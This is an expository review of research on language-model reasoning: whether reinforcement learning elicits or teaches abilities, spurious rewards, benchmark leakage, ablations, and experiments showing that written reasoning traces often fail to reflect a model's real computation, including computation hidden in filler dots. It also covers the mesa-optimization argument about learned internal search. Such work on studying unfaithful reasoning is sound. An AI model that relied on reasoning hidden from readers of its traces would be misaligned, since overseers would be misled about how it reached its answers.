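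The lists of solved problems support the same conclusion. The base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems in at least one attempt. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. The base model also solved 19 of the 20 programming problems that the trained model solved in one batch. The researchers then measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's answers. They found these answers typical of the base model's more probable outputs, but checked only two problems.

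I think the evidence for elicitation is good in these models, but "the base model could already do it" is a generous description of one success in a thousand attempts. Suppose a solution needs ten steps and the base model gets each right half the time. It will get all ten right about once in 1,024 attempts, so its pass@1024, the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts, is 63%. If training raises the chance for each step to 95%, the model solves the problem in about 60% of single attempts. By the pass@k standard it has learned nothing new, though a teacher would probably say that a pupil who improved this much had learned to solve the problem.

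### Longer training, and right answers for wrong reasons

One reply is that the experiments stopped too early. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model with reinforcement learning for much longer than usual and argue that it found strategies the base model couldn't reach. They report that their trained models beat the base models across a wide range of k (the number of attempts per task), including on tasks where the base models failed however many attempts they had. How much the models improved depended strongly on how competent the base model was at the task and how long training lasted.

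This seems to contradict the table above, where more training lowered pass@256, but both results may be right. Liu and his colleagues suggested that earlier experiments covered only one subject, such as mathematics, and ended before the model had explored much. A model trained longer on the same 2,000 olympiad problems may just become more likely to repeat the kinds of solution it already produces.

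A base model that always fails is better evidence for new ability than one that rarely succeeds, but "always" can only mean in every attempt the researchers made. If a model fails 1,024 times in a row, its true chance of success could still be as high as 0.3%, since a model with that chance would fail that many times in a row about one time in twenty. As with R1, a model learns nothing from such a problem while every attempt fails, so it would have to learn the steps on easier problems and then combine them. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (June 2026) takes up this idea and argues that a curriculum, meaning a planned order of training problems, can take a model beyond what its base model can do.

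In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) object to the pass@k measure itself. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of finding the right one in 1,024 attempts, and language models guess far better than chance. If base models often reach right answers through wrong reasoning, pass@k at large k overstates what they can do.

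Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. They used it to compare the base model Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained with RLVR. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as before. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed well ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was especially clear on AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. The difference was much smaller on two easier tests, and RLVR brought no improvement on Minerva, perhaps because the RLVR training used only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

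There were too many chains to read by hand, so another language model judged each one several times. The team reported results under three rules for accepting a chain (at least one favourable verdict, a majority, or all of them) and checked some of the hardest cases themselves. The judge's errors could favour either model. If it accepts 2% of flawed chains, and the base model has 50 flawed chains with right answers to one problem, there is a 64% chance that it accepts at least one, which would inflate the base model's score. If it rejects sound reasoning because the layout is messy, that would favour the trained model, whose style is closer to the judge's own. In their hand checks, Yue and colleagues found sound reasoning for most hard problems, but they tested a smaller model and far fewer cases.

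Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only the final answer can improve reasoning. Let α be the chance that a sound chain of reasoning ends in the right answer, β the chance that a flawed one does, and q the share of chains that are sound. The group's average reward is qα + (1 − q)β. On average, sound chains score (1 − q)(α − β) above this and flawed chains score q(α − β) below it. With α = 0.9, β = 0.1 and q = 0.2, the group average is 0.26, and sound chains score 0.64 above it while flawed chains score 0.16 below, so training favours sound chains.

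The argument assumes that α is larger than β, which the researchers admit can fail when a model habitually reasons badly but still reaches right answers. The argument also does little to show whether training creates new ability. Training can only reward a sound chain that the model has already written, so the mathematics describes elicitation at least as well as teaching. The speed of the change also fits elicitation. In the team's training run, CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024 rose noticeably within 20 steps, or about 320 small weight updates.

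### Rewards that carry no information

If RLVR mainly elicits abilities, the rewards may not need to be very accurate. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how inaccurate the rewards could be. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen specialised for mathematics, with five different reward rules and kept everything else the same. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

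| Which answers earn a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers that match the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Answers that match a wrong answer the model often gives | 24.1 |
| A random half of all answers | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 |

The model gained 29.1 points when rewarded for correct answers and 21.4 when rewarded at random, so it could make most of the gain without any information about which answers were correct. Without the other four runs, a reader would naturally credit the whole 29.1 points to learning from correct answers. The remaining 7.7 points are not necessarily all that correct rewards taught the model, since the two runs may have improved in different ways.

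A random reward can have an effect because of a safeguard in GRPO called clipping. Training reuses each batch of answers for several updates, and clipping blocks further changes to a token's probability in one direction once it has moved too far that way, typically by more than 20%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a numerical example. A token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6 or fall to 0.4 before clipping applies, so random increases and decreases roughly cancel out. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which is impossible to reach because probabilities can't exceed 1. Clipping therefore blocks some decreases for that token but no increases. Over many updates, this makes the model's already likely behaviour even more likely.

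Shao and colleagues tested whether clipping caused the gain from random rewards by switching it off in three different ways. Without clipping, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain, and performance rose or fell by chance across runs with different random choices. This control rules out the idea that any training at all would have helped. They left the exact mechanism open in the first version of the paper, but had made clipping their main explanation by the February 2026 revision.

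The habit that training strengthened was at least partly writing Python code. The model wrote code in 65% of its answers and predicted the output, since it could not run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, far more often than its answers in plain language. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to over 90%. To check that the code mattered, the researchers made the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python". This raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training, which is direct evidence of elicitation. The same sentence lowered the score of one of Meta's Llama models from 36.8% to 15.2%.

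Code explains only part of the gains. When the researchers rewarded only answers without code, the gain from the "any boxed answer" rule disappeared, but the gain from rewarding wrong answers survived on MATH-500. Rewarding correct answers also still worked. In the original run with correct rewards, code use rose and then fell as the model got better at reasoning in plain language, so that run may have involved some real learning.

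The spurious rewards did little for models outside the Qwen family and sometimes made them worse. OLMo2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gained substantially only when the rewards were correct. Many papers on RLVR had tested their methods only on Qwen models, so their gains may be weak evidence about the methods.

Some of those gains may also reflect a low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained to reason better should at least beat its base model when that model is given a few worked examples in the prompt, which requires no training. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse on MATH-500 with the standard chat format than without it, and that much of the apparent gain from training only brought the models back to the scores they got without it. The prompt format, rather than any change in reasoning, explains that part of the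 gain.

### Test problems the model had seen before

Wu and his colleagues suspected that Qwen also had the advantage of having already seen the test. They gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and checked whether the models could write the rest word for word. One MATH-500 problem begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is" and goes on to ask about when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, which nobody could deduce from the opening. Given about that much of the text, a Qwen model produced the rest of the question and the right answer, 7.

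| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: problems completed exactly | Llama3.1-8B: problems completed exactly |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen failed completely on the two newest tests, which its developers couldn't have included in its training data. This makes leaked problems a much better explanation than a general ability to complete mathematical sentences.

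To test whether the leak explained the effect of random rewards, the researchers needed problems that no model could have seen, so they wrote a program that generates long arithmetic expressions from random numbers. They trained Qwen on 700 of these at a time. The answers have many decimal places and the model hardly ever gets them exactly right, so the researchers used a graded reward that rises towards 1 as the model's answer gets closer. With accurate rewards, the model improved steadily and did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought no reliable gain, and with inverted rewards, performance collapsed.

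Wu and colleagues conclude from their long-arithmetic experiment that Qwen's mathematical strength is not the reason random rewards work, and that the model was recalling leaked answers. The first conclusion is fair if "strength" means something that would show up on any mathematical task. The experiment doesn't establish the second, because long arithmetic is not only new to the model but also requires different skills from MATH-500, and the reward was graded instead of right or wrong. Some of the evidence from Shao and colleagues is also evidence against simple recall, since Qwen kept its accuracy when they changed the numbers in familiar problems. A stored answer would then be wrong, although a stored method could still work.

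Leaked answers and a habit of writing code probably both contributed. To separate their effects, one could train with random rewards and compare the gain on leaked problems with the gain on new problems of the same kind and difficulty. The AIME results come fairly close to this comparison. On the 2024 problems, some of which had leaked, random rewards and wrong rewards each added 10.2 points. On the 2025 problems, the rewards other than correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. But with 30 problems a year, a single problem is worth more than 3 points. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also studies random rewards, using training data believed to be new to Qwen. It bases this belief on Qwen's published list of sources, not on a test of recall. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the recalled answers inside the network.

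The leak also affects the argument over pass@k. A base model that has stored an answer may well produce it at least once in 256 attempts, which would make the model seem able to solve more problems than it can. Many of the comparisons by Yue and his colleagues used Qwen models on MATH500 and AIME 2024. But they found the same pattern with Llama, which showed hardly any sign of having seen the problems, so leakage can't be the whole reason base models catch up.

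### Removing the part that was supposed to matter

The same method can test claims about a model's design. In June 2025 the Singapore company Sapient published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a model with only 27 million weights. It reportedly scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that each show a few pairs of coloured grids and ask for the grid that completes another pair. Sapient credited the result to a brain-inspired design in which a slow "planner" network and a fast "worker" network take turns updating a shared internal state.

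ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, first checked the score. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025) reports 32% on puzzles that aren't available online, which is lower than 41% but too high for a model that had only memorised the public ones. The gain was therefore real, which left the question of which part of the system produced it.

| Change to the system | Effect on the public puzzles |
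|---|---|
| Replace the planner and worker with an ordinary transformer of the same size | Within about 5 points of the original |
| Let the model revise its answer once instead of not at all | 13 points higher |
| Let it make eight passes instead of one | Score doubles |
| Train only on the 400 puzzles used for evaluation, leaving out 560 others | Falls from 41% to 31% |
| Use 300 altered copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Almost no loss |

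ARC Prize replaced the advertised design with a transformer, the standard design for language models, without any tuning. The original also used more computation, which may explain part of the remaining difference between the two. The advertised design therefore contributed little. An outer loop that feeds the model's answer back in for revision contributed much more, though the original paper hardly discussed it.

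Most of the loop's benefit came from revising answers during training rather than from extra computation when answering. In a further test, a model that trained with up to 16 passes and then answered in a single pass still beat a model trained with one pass by more than 15 points.

The model trained on the example pairs of the 400 evaluation puzzles but never saw the answers it had to give, so this wasn't cheating. But this training changes what the score means, because the model learned each test puzzle mostly from that puzzle's own examples and relatively little from practice on others. It can't attempt a puzzle that wasn't part of its training.

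Ablations can mislead when two parts do the same job. A system might score 40% with parts A and B, 39% with either alone and 20% with neither. Removing one part at a time would then suggest that each adds only one point, although together they add 20. ARC Prize partly guarded against this by comparing the two designs at several numbers of passes. With one pass, the loop couldn't have made up for a weaker network, and the two designs scored the same.

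A later model, the Tiny Recursive Model, supports the same conclusion. It has about 7 million weights and a single network instead of a planner and a worker, but it keeps the repeated revision. ARC Prize reports that it scores about 45% on ARC-AGI-1. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) also examines how much of this model's performance comes from its design and how much from computation at test time or from information about particular puzzles.

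### From small open models to frontier products

These results may not carry over to the systems that the largest companies sell. The language models in these experiments had at most 32 billion weights, and most had 7 or 8 billion. Shao and colleagues limit their conclusion about elicitation to the amounts of computation that open projects use. Companies may train for far longer and on many more kinds of task, and *ProRL* gives some reason to think this matters. Even Yue and colleagues think that more training, or letting a model act and get feedback over many turns, might produce abilities that the base model lacks.

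The effects also differed between open models of similar size. Random rewards helped Qwen but not Llama, so someone who had studied only Qwen would have predicted Llama's result wrongly. There is even less reason to assume that a closed model behaves like Qwen, because its training data and rewards are secret.

An outsider can't easily repeat these experiments on a closed product. Measuring pass@k before and after reinforcement learning requires the base model, and companies usually sell only the finished one. Training it again with random rewards requires the weights. A customer can still run the easiest of these tests, which is to give the product the first 60% of a published problem and see whether it writes the rest. If it does, the problem was probably in the training data. Failure to complete the problem is weaker evidence, because the seller may have trained the product not to recite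 memorized text.

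## Experiments that change the written reasoning

Experimenters can test whether a trace helped the model reach its answer by cutting the trace short, putting a mistake in it or replacing it with dots, and seeing whether the answer changes. Reading the trace can't show this, especially as traces often leave out what influenced the answer. When longer traces come with better answers, the results can help show whether the improvement reflects better steps or just more computation.

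### Three accounts of why a trace helps

Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 and writes "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408". On the simplest account, the model uses these steps to reach the answer, so it works out 68, writes it down and uses it in the final sum. *State over Tokens* (2025) proposes a version of this account in which the written reasoning stores the state of a process that runs across many separate computations. It warns that a token's role in that process may differ from its meaning in English.

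Written reasoning might also help because its length allows more computation. The network goes through a fixed number of stages for each token, so every extra token gives it more activations to use before it has to answer. The choice of words might then make no difference.

Kambhampati, the computer scientist who reviewed DeepSeek's R1 paper, told Quanta Magazine that his working hypothesis is "approximate retrieval" from the training data, which lies between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this view, the trace steers retrieval by adding text to the model's input that makes a suitable answer more likely to follow, much as mumbling can jog a person's memory. Related words may help even if they don't describe how the model gets its answer.

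| Change to the trace | If the steps carry the solution | If length buys computation | If the words steer retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut it short | Score falls when a needed result is lost | Score falls with the length removed | Score falls when the most suggestive words are lost |
| Change 68 to 78 | Answer becomes 418 | No effect | Little effect, since the text still looks like multiplication |
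| Paraphrase it | No effect if the results remain | No effect at the same length | Score may change with the wording |
| Replace it with dots | Gain disappears | Gain remains | Most of the gain disappears |

The accounts can all be partly true, and different ones may fit different tasks. The retrieval account is the hardest to test because, as Quanta describes it, dots might also work under the right conditions. Its clearest prediction is that a trace should help most on problems that resemble worked examples in the training data.

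### Dots in place of words

In 2023, researchers found that commercial models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 did no better when a row of dots came between the question and the answer. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, asked whether a language model could learn to use such filler. Their main task gives a list of digit groups, such as 75, 22 and 13, and asks whether any three of them add up to a multiple of ten in every position. These three do, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both equal 10. A model can split the task into small sums, one for each pair of groups, and do them in parallel across a row of dots because none depends on another.

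Pfau and his colleagues trained a very small model, with 34 million weights, on 10 million examples. When the list had 12 groups, the model scored 100% with dots and 66%, close to chance, without them. With six groups, it could learn the task with or without dots. To check that the model used the dots, they froze most of the network, retrained its last part to answer with fewer dots, and found that accuracy rose with the number of dots.

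The model needed special training to do this. Half of its examples contained dots, and the other half contained a written solution that split the problem into the same independent sums. When the researchers trained it on dots alone, it stayed at about 71%, no better than without dots. Training on written solutions whose later steps depended on earlier ones almost never helped it use dots either. Human reasoning usually has that form, so the researchers thought the language models of 2024 were unlikely to benefit from filler.

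Stronger models have since benefited from filler tokens without any such training. In December 2025 Ryan Greenblatt reported tests on several commercial models. According to *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026), 300 counting tokens before the answer raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that chain three facts together. Brauer and her colleagues then tested two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, which had no reinforcement learning for written reasoning. The prompts included five worked examples with filler.

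| Task | DeepSeek V3, without and with filler | Kimi K2, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Add two facts (the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon) | 21.1% and 24.1% | 27.3% and 35.6% |
| Find the last letter of a name the model has to recall | 61% and 70% | 69% and 75% |
| Solve a short chain of equations | 31.1% and 61.0% | 18.4% and 36.4% |

Dots, numbers in order and the alphabet all helped by similar amounts. If the gain came from words steering retrieval, we would expect such different fillers to have different effects. The equation results are also hard to explain by retrieval, because the question contains every value the model needs, yet filler helped DeepSeek V3 most on that task. Filler placed before the question didn't help. This makes sense if the model uses the extra tokens for computation, since it processes text in order and can't work on a question it hasn't reached.

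Wording still had some effect, however. On sums that involved one fact, scores were about 10 points lower with scrambled numbers or letters than with ordered ones, perhaps because an irregular sequence disrupts the computation. The benefit also varied between models. Qwen 3 480B gained 4 points on the letter task and nothing on addition.

A reasoning model can also benefit from filler. Brauer and her colleagues stopped Kimi K2.5 from writing its usual trace and asked it to produce the filler itself, which it did in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, it scored 45.8% on the equations after counting to 25, up from 28.7% without filler. Some of the gain from a long trace could therefore come from extra computation, even when every sentence in the trace looks relevant.

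### Results that have to be written down

Dots can't replace every trace. Information in the network passes from earlier stages to later ones, so a result that emerges at the last stage can reach the first only if it is written out, for example as a number, and the software feeds it back in as input. Dots don't record results, so they only add room for parallel work, while a trace also allows a longer series of dependent steps.

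In some problems, each step depends on the result of the previous one, as when tracking the order of several cups through a long series of swaps. Pfau and colleagues cite theoretical results that a transformer can't solve such problems at every length without writing down intermediate steps, even if it can produce a large number of filler dots. These results rest on a widely accepted conjecture in computer science. A long enough written trace removes the limit. The results cover problems of unlimited length, so a network with many layers may still track a short series of swaps in its activations.

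*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) tested which parts of the text a model needs. Reducing the traces to numbers and symbols hardly changed performance. The researchers also trained models to store each intermediate number in one special token with no readable meaning. These models multiplied five-digit numbers better than models with ordinary traces, though the special tokens worked less well when they had to hold larger numbers. Both changes discard the wording and keep the intermediate results, as an extreme paraphrase would. At least for arithmetic, this evidence favours the view that the steps carry the solution over the view that ordinary phrasing steers the model.

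### Traces about the wrong maze

Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University did the best-known experiment with irrelevant traces. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Some models were trained on solutions alone. Others were also trained on traces from A*, a standard search algorithm, which listed the cells it explored and the estimated length of a path to the goal through each one. A third set was trained on the right solutions but with "swapped" traces from unrelated mazes.

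Each model trained on 500,000 mazes, and the researchers tested it on 1,000 new mazes of each kind. One set of training mazes had no loops, and the other had randomly placed walls. The open caves in the table have loops and chambers.

| Training mazes | Training text | New mazes of the same kind | Open caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | Solutions only | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| No loops | Correct traces | 79.9% | 0.0% |
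| No loops | Swapped traces | 83.3% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | Correct traces | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Random walls | Swapped traces | 89.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet they did at least as well as the others in these tests. Their written steps can't have led to the solution in any way a reader would recognise. But the traces were swapped only in the training data, and each model wrote its own trace at test time, so the experiment doesn't show that replacing a trained model's trace would be harmless. A model trained on correct traces may rely on the traces it writes. That could even be why it did worse on the mazes with random walls, if a mistake in its written search led it to a wrong path.

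The result also gives little direct support to approximate retrieval. The test mazes were new, and a model could have stored solutions to only a tiny share of all possible mazes. Extra computation explains the result better, because a trace of any content gives the network more tokens to work with. Alternatively, the benefit may have come during training, since even a trace from the wrong maze contains thousands of examples of moves between neighbouring cells, which the solutions-only model didn't see. Replacing the finished model's trace with dots would help separate these explanations.

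The researchers also checked traces from the models trained on correct traces. On the hardest mazes in one test, only 51.8% of the correct solutions came with a valid trace. This standard is strict, because a single illegal step invalidates a trace of several thousand tokens. Reinforcement learning then raised one model's accuracy on loop-free mazes from 40.8% to 63.7%, while the share of its correct solutions with valid traces fell from 89.0% to 52.1%. Wen and colleagues had found that similar training made sound reasoning more common, but in a far larger model that was first trained on ordinary language. An investigator therefore can't assume that a gain in accuracy from reinforcement learning reflects an improvement in the written steps.

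### Which steps change the answer

Large models write in ordinary language, so nobody can check their traces with a simple program. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, instead measured how much each step affected the answer. They tested open reasoning models on school and competition mathematics, and have since extended the work to models from 2026. For each step, they stopped the trace, added "The final result is" and recorded the probability of the full trace's answer. They then slightly changed the numbers in the step and repeated the measurement.

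The comparison was made under two conditions. When the earlier steps are intact, it shows whether the step is necessary. When they also contain altered numbers, it shows whether the step can lead the model to the answer without their support. The score is the average size of the two differences. Suppose altering a step lowers the probability of the answer from 95% to 94% when the earlier steps are intact, and from 50% to 20% when they aren't. The differences are 0.01 and 0.30, so the score is 0.155. Without the second condition, two steps that state the same result would both look useless, because the model could use either one without the other.

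The researchers call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less, an average difference of at most half a percentage point. On the MATH competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. In some decorative steps the model seemed to be checking its work, so phrases like "wait, let me check that" aren't good evidence of a check that affects the answer.

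Steps that each count as decorative could still have a large effect together. A hundred steps that each raised the probability by 0.4 points would raise it by 40 points in total. To test this, the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces and asked for the answer again. The model kept most of its accuracy, whereas deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered it. They also trained a smaller model on 300 shortened traces. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88% while its average trace fell from 732 tokens to 488. The researchers call this a 66% reduction, but it is a reduction of a third.

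Even so, the deletion test may exaggerate how little the steps contribute. *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) found that language models' performance on its reasoning problems depended mainly on whether the final answer was visible in the prompt, and much less on the reasoning steps. A shortened trace may still state the answer near its end, in which case the model only has to copy it. The proportion of decorative steps may also depend on the problems chosen, because a model needs few of the steps it writes when a problem is easy for it or appeared in its training data.

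Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, found that some sentences in a model's reasoning have a large effect on its final answer. They used a 14-billion-weight reasoning model from DeepSeek and ten MATH problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect trace, averaging 144 sentences. At each sentence, they had the model continue 100 times from just before it and 100 times from just after it. From the first group, they kept only the continuations that replaced the sentence with one that clearly differed in meaning, then compared the two groups' final answers.

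When researchers let the model continue the trace after a sentence, the answers changed most for sentences that set out a plan, expressed doubt or turned back from an approach, and less for calculations. When the same researchers stopped the trace after each sentence and made the model answer, calculations mattered most. Stopping the trace shows which sentence supplies a result, while continuing it shows which sentence sends the model towards that result.

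In one of Bogdan and his colleagues' problems, the model has to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It starts by multiplying five digits by four bits each, which gives 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. A sentence proposing to convert the number directly would contain no result, but it could change the final answer. Zhao and her co-authors' method might miss such a sentence, since it may have no number to alter and they ask for the answer before the model has carried out the plan. Their finding that many steps are decorative is therefore compatible with a few sentences deciding the answer. However, Bogdan and his colleagues' evidence comes from only 20 traces, and from problems chosen because the model was unreliable on them.

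### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Another kind of experiment makes the task longer without editing the trace. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and ten need 1,023.

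The Apple researchers compared pairs of models such as DeepSeek's R1 and V3, where one writes a long reasoning trace and the other doesn't. On small puzzles, the model without a long trace did as well or better. On medium ones, the reasoning model did better even when both had the same number of tokens, so length alone didn't explain its advantage. On large ones, both scored close to zero. As the puzzles neared the size at which the reasoning models failed, those models began to write shorter traces, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt didn't help. If the written steps carried a general procedure, one would expect a model to keep following it as the tower grew.

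*A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, treated the result as a reason not to trust such systems with anything important. Willison was less impressed in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, and compared the puzzles to other trick questions that can be made longer until a model runs out of output tokens.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment that Lawsen says Claude Opus mostly wrote, makes more specific objections. Some of the larger River Crossing puzzles have no solution, so every model was bound to fail them. Models also sometimes stopped on purpose, and one wrote that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one, although he ran only a few trials.

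The objection about River Crossing is right, but the Apple team also reported failures with three pairs of travellers, a solvable puzzle that takes 11 moves. Token limits explain only part of the Hanoi result. By Lawsen's corrected estimate, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 or 13 disks, and most models' accuracy collapsed before nine. His request for a program also changes the task. Programs for the Tower of Hanoi are common in textbooks, so a model could retrieve one without being able to carry out hundreds of moves itself.

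Small errors explain some of the collapse. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will solve the puzzle with five disks in 73% of attempts, with eight disks in 8%, and with ten disks almost never, even though it is equally good at every move. But this doesn't explain why the traces got shorter. *LEAD* (2026) describes a design that supplies the best strategy and makes the model write both the next move and the resulting position, so an experimenter can distinguish choosing a wrong move from losing track of the disks. In one condition the model sees only the current position, which removes the effect of a long history.

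In 2026 Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the Apple results were "wrong" and came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. He said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem, but the article gives no figures for this. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that errors still accumulate into a sharp collapse on the Tower of Hanoi. Its models include GPT-5 Pro, which is older than GPT-5.5, so the paper doesn't test Bubeck's claim about newer models.

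*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) gives his general point some support. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro did well on block-stacking puzzles, and its reasoning grew steadily longer as the required plan did. The paper takes this as evidence that the model works through a step-by-step algorithm. Length is weak evidence for that, since Valmeekam and his colleagues found that the length of their models' traces closely tracked the difficulty of familiar mazes but hardly tracked the difficulty of unfamiliar ones. Gemini's success on a disguised version of the puzzle is better evidence.

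Outsiders can check whether newer models still collapse. The puzzles have simple rules, a short program can verify every move, and anyone with a paid account can run the test. Writing out the moves for a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi takes only about 10,000 tokens. The tester should use solvable puzzles, switch off tools, repeat each size many times and count the reasoning tokens billed. Since developers may have trained their models on these famous puzzles, the tester should also include versions with unfamiliar rules.

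The same test can't establish why the older models failed. To confirm that a training quirk was responsible, someone would need to know what the quirk was and train models with and without it. OpenAI could do this for its own models, but it has no obvious way of knowing how Anthropic trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models Apple tested.

### The computation between the words

Most customers can't edit traces either, because the largest companies withhold them. Even with an open model, the response to an edit can have several explanations. Suppose an experimenter changes 68 to 78 in the multiplication above and the model still answers 408. The model may never have used the written number, or it may have used it, noticed the error and corrected it without saying so.

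An edit can also create text that the model would never have written, and the model's response to it may be unlike its normal behaviour. Bogdan and his colleagues partly avoid this by having the model write the replacement sentences. Their method still measures only how one piece of text affects later text, so it doesn't show how the network produced a plan or whether the answer was already determined.

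The gap between text and computation is especially clear with rows of dots, because the dots are the same for every question but the computation isn't. Brauer and her colleagues translated the activations at the dots into the words and numbers they most resembled, and recovered the intermediate values in 82% to 94% of cases with the help of another language model. They also copied the activations at the dots from one question to another. In sums with one fact and 100 dots, this typically moved the first question's answer from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible outputs for the second question, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. When DeepSeek V3 failed to add two facts correctly, the activations usually contained both numbers but not their sum, so the model had recalled the facts and failed at the addition.

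## How internal measurements can separate search from learned shortcuts

Brauer and her colleagues worked out what a network was computing at the dots by translating its activations and copying them from one question to another. Other researchers have used these and related methods to investigate whether game-playing networks work out the consequences of their moves or rely on learned shortcuts that usually pick good ones. This question is similar to whether a gain comes from a learned procedure or from retrieval, but in a game the rules are known and a program can check which moves are right.

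### What search would look like inside

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) argues that whether a system searches depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour. In the paper's sense, a system searches if it looks through possibilities, such as plans, for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so, because its designer did the searching. Training likewise searches through possible weights. The resulting network may only apply what training found, or it may run a search of its own, in which case the paper calls it a mesa-optimizer.

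Strong play alone therefore can't show that a network searches. Suppose one chess program examines every continuation three moves deep, and another has stored the first program's choice for each position in a test. They will get identical scores on that test, although, like the two exclusive-or circuits, they work differently inside. Testing new positions would distinguish the stored table from search, but it might not distinguish search from a large collection of general rules, such as "attack two pieces at once with a knight", because good rules work in new positions too.

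The search discussed here happens within the network, unlike the search software that people suspected in o1, which would run a network many times and compare the results. Researchers have tested three increasingly strong claims about what happens inside the network.

| Claim | What the network must contain |
|---|---|
| Look-ahead | Information about later moves that affects the choice of the present move |
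| A plan in use | A sequence of future actions that an observer can read from the activations, and that changes the behaviour when someone edits it |
| Search | Several candidate plans, an evaluation of each, and a choice of the one with the highest value |

The last two definitions follow *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024). A network could look ahead along a single line of play without comparing it with any other, so evidence for look-ahead alone isn't evidence for search.

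### Reading, removing and swapping activations

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested the first claim on Leela Chess Zero in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. Leela normally combines a neural network with software that explores many possible sequences of moves. The researchers removed that software and studied the network alone, which reads one board and assigns a probability to every legal move. The network is still a strong player without the software. A bot that used only a slightly smaller Leela network reached ratings above 2600 on the chess website Lichess.

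The rival explanation was that Leela applies many simple rules to the current board. To make those rules less likely to succeed, the team took 900,000 puzzles and discarded those that a much weaker network could solve. They also discarded the puzzles Leela got wrong, because there was no reason to expect the network to contain the best line of play for those. About 22,500 puzzles remained. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook moves to h4 for checkmate. If Leela looks ahead, the network should contain information about h4 before White's first move.

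Leela's design let the researchers look for signs of search at particular squares and layers. The network is a transformer that treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token, so every square has its own activations in each of the 15 layers. Components called attention heads copy information from one square's activations to another's.

Probing tests whether someone can read a piece of information from the activations:

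1. Run the network on thousands of positions and save the activations.
2. Label each position with the variable of interest, such as the destination of the third move.
3. Fit a simple predictor, the probe, that estimates the label from the activations.
4. Test the probe on positions it hasn't seen, and repeat the procedure on a network with random weights.

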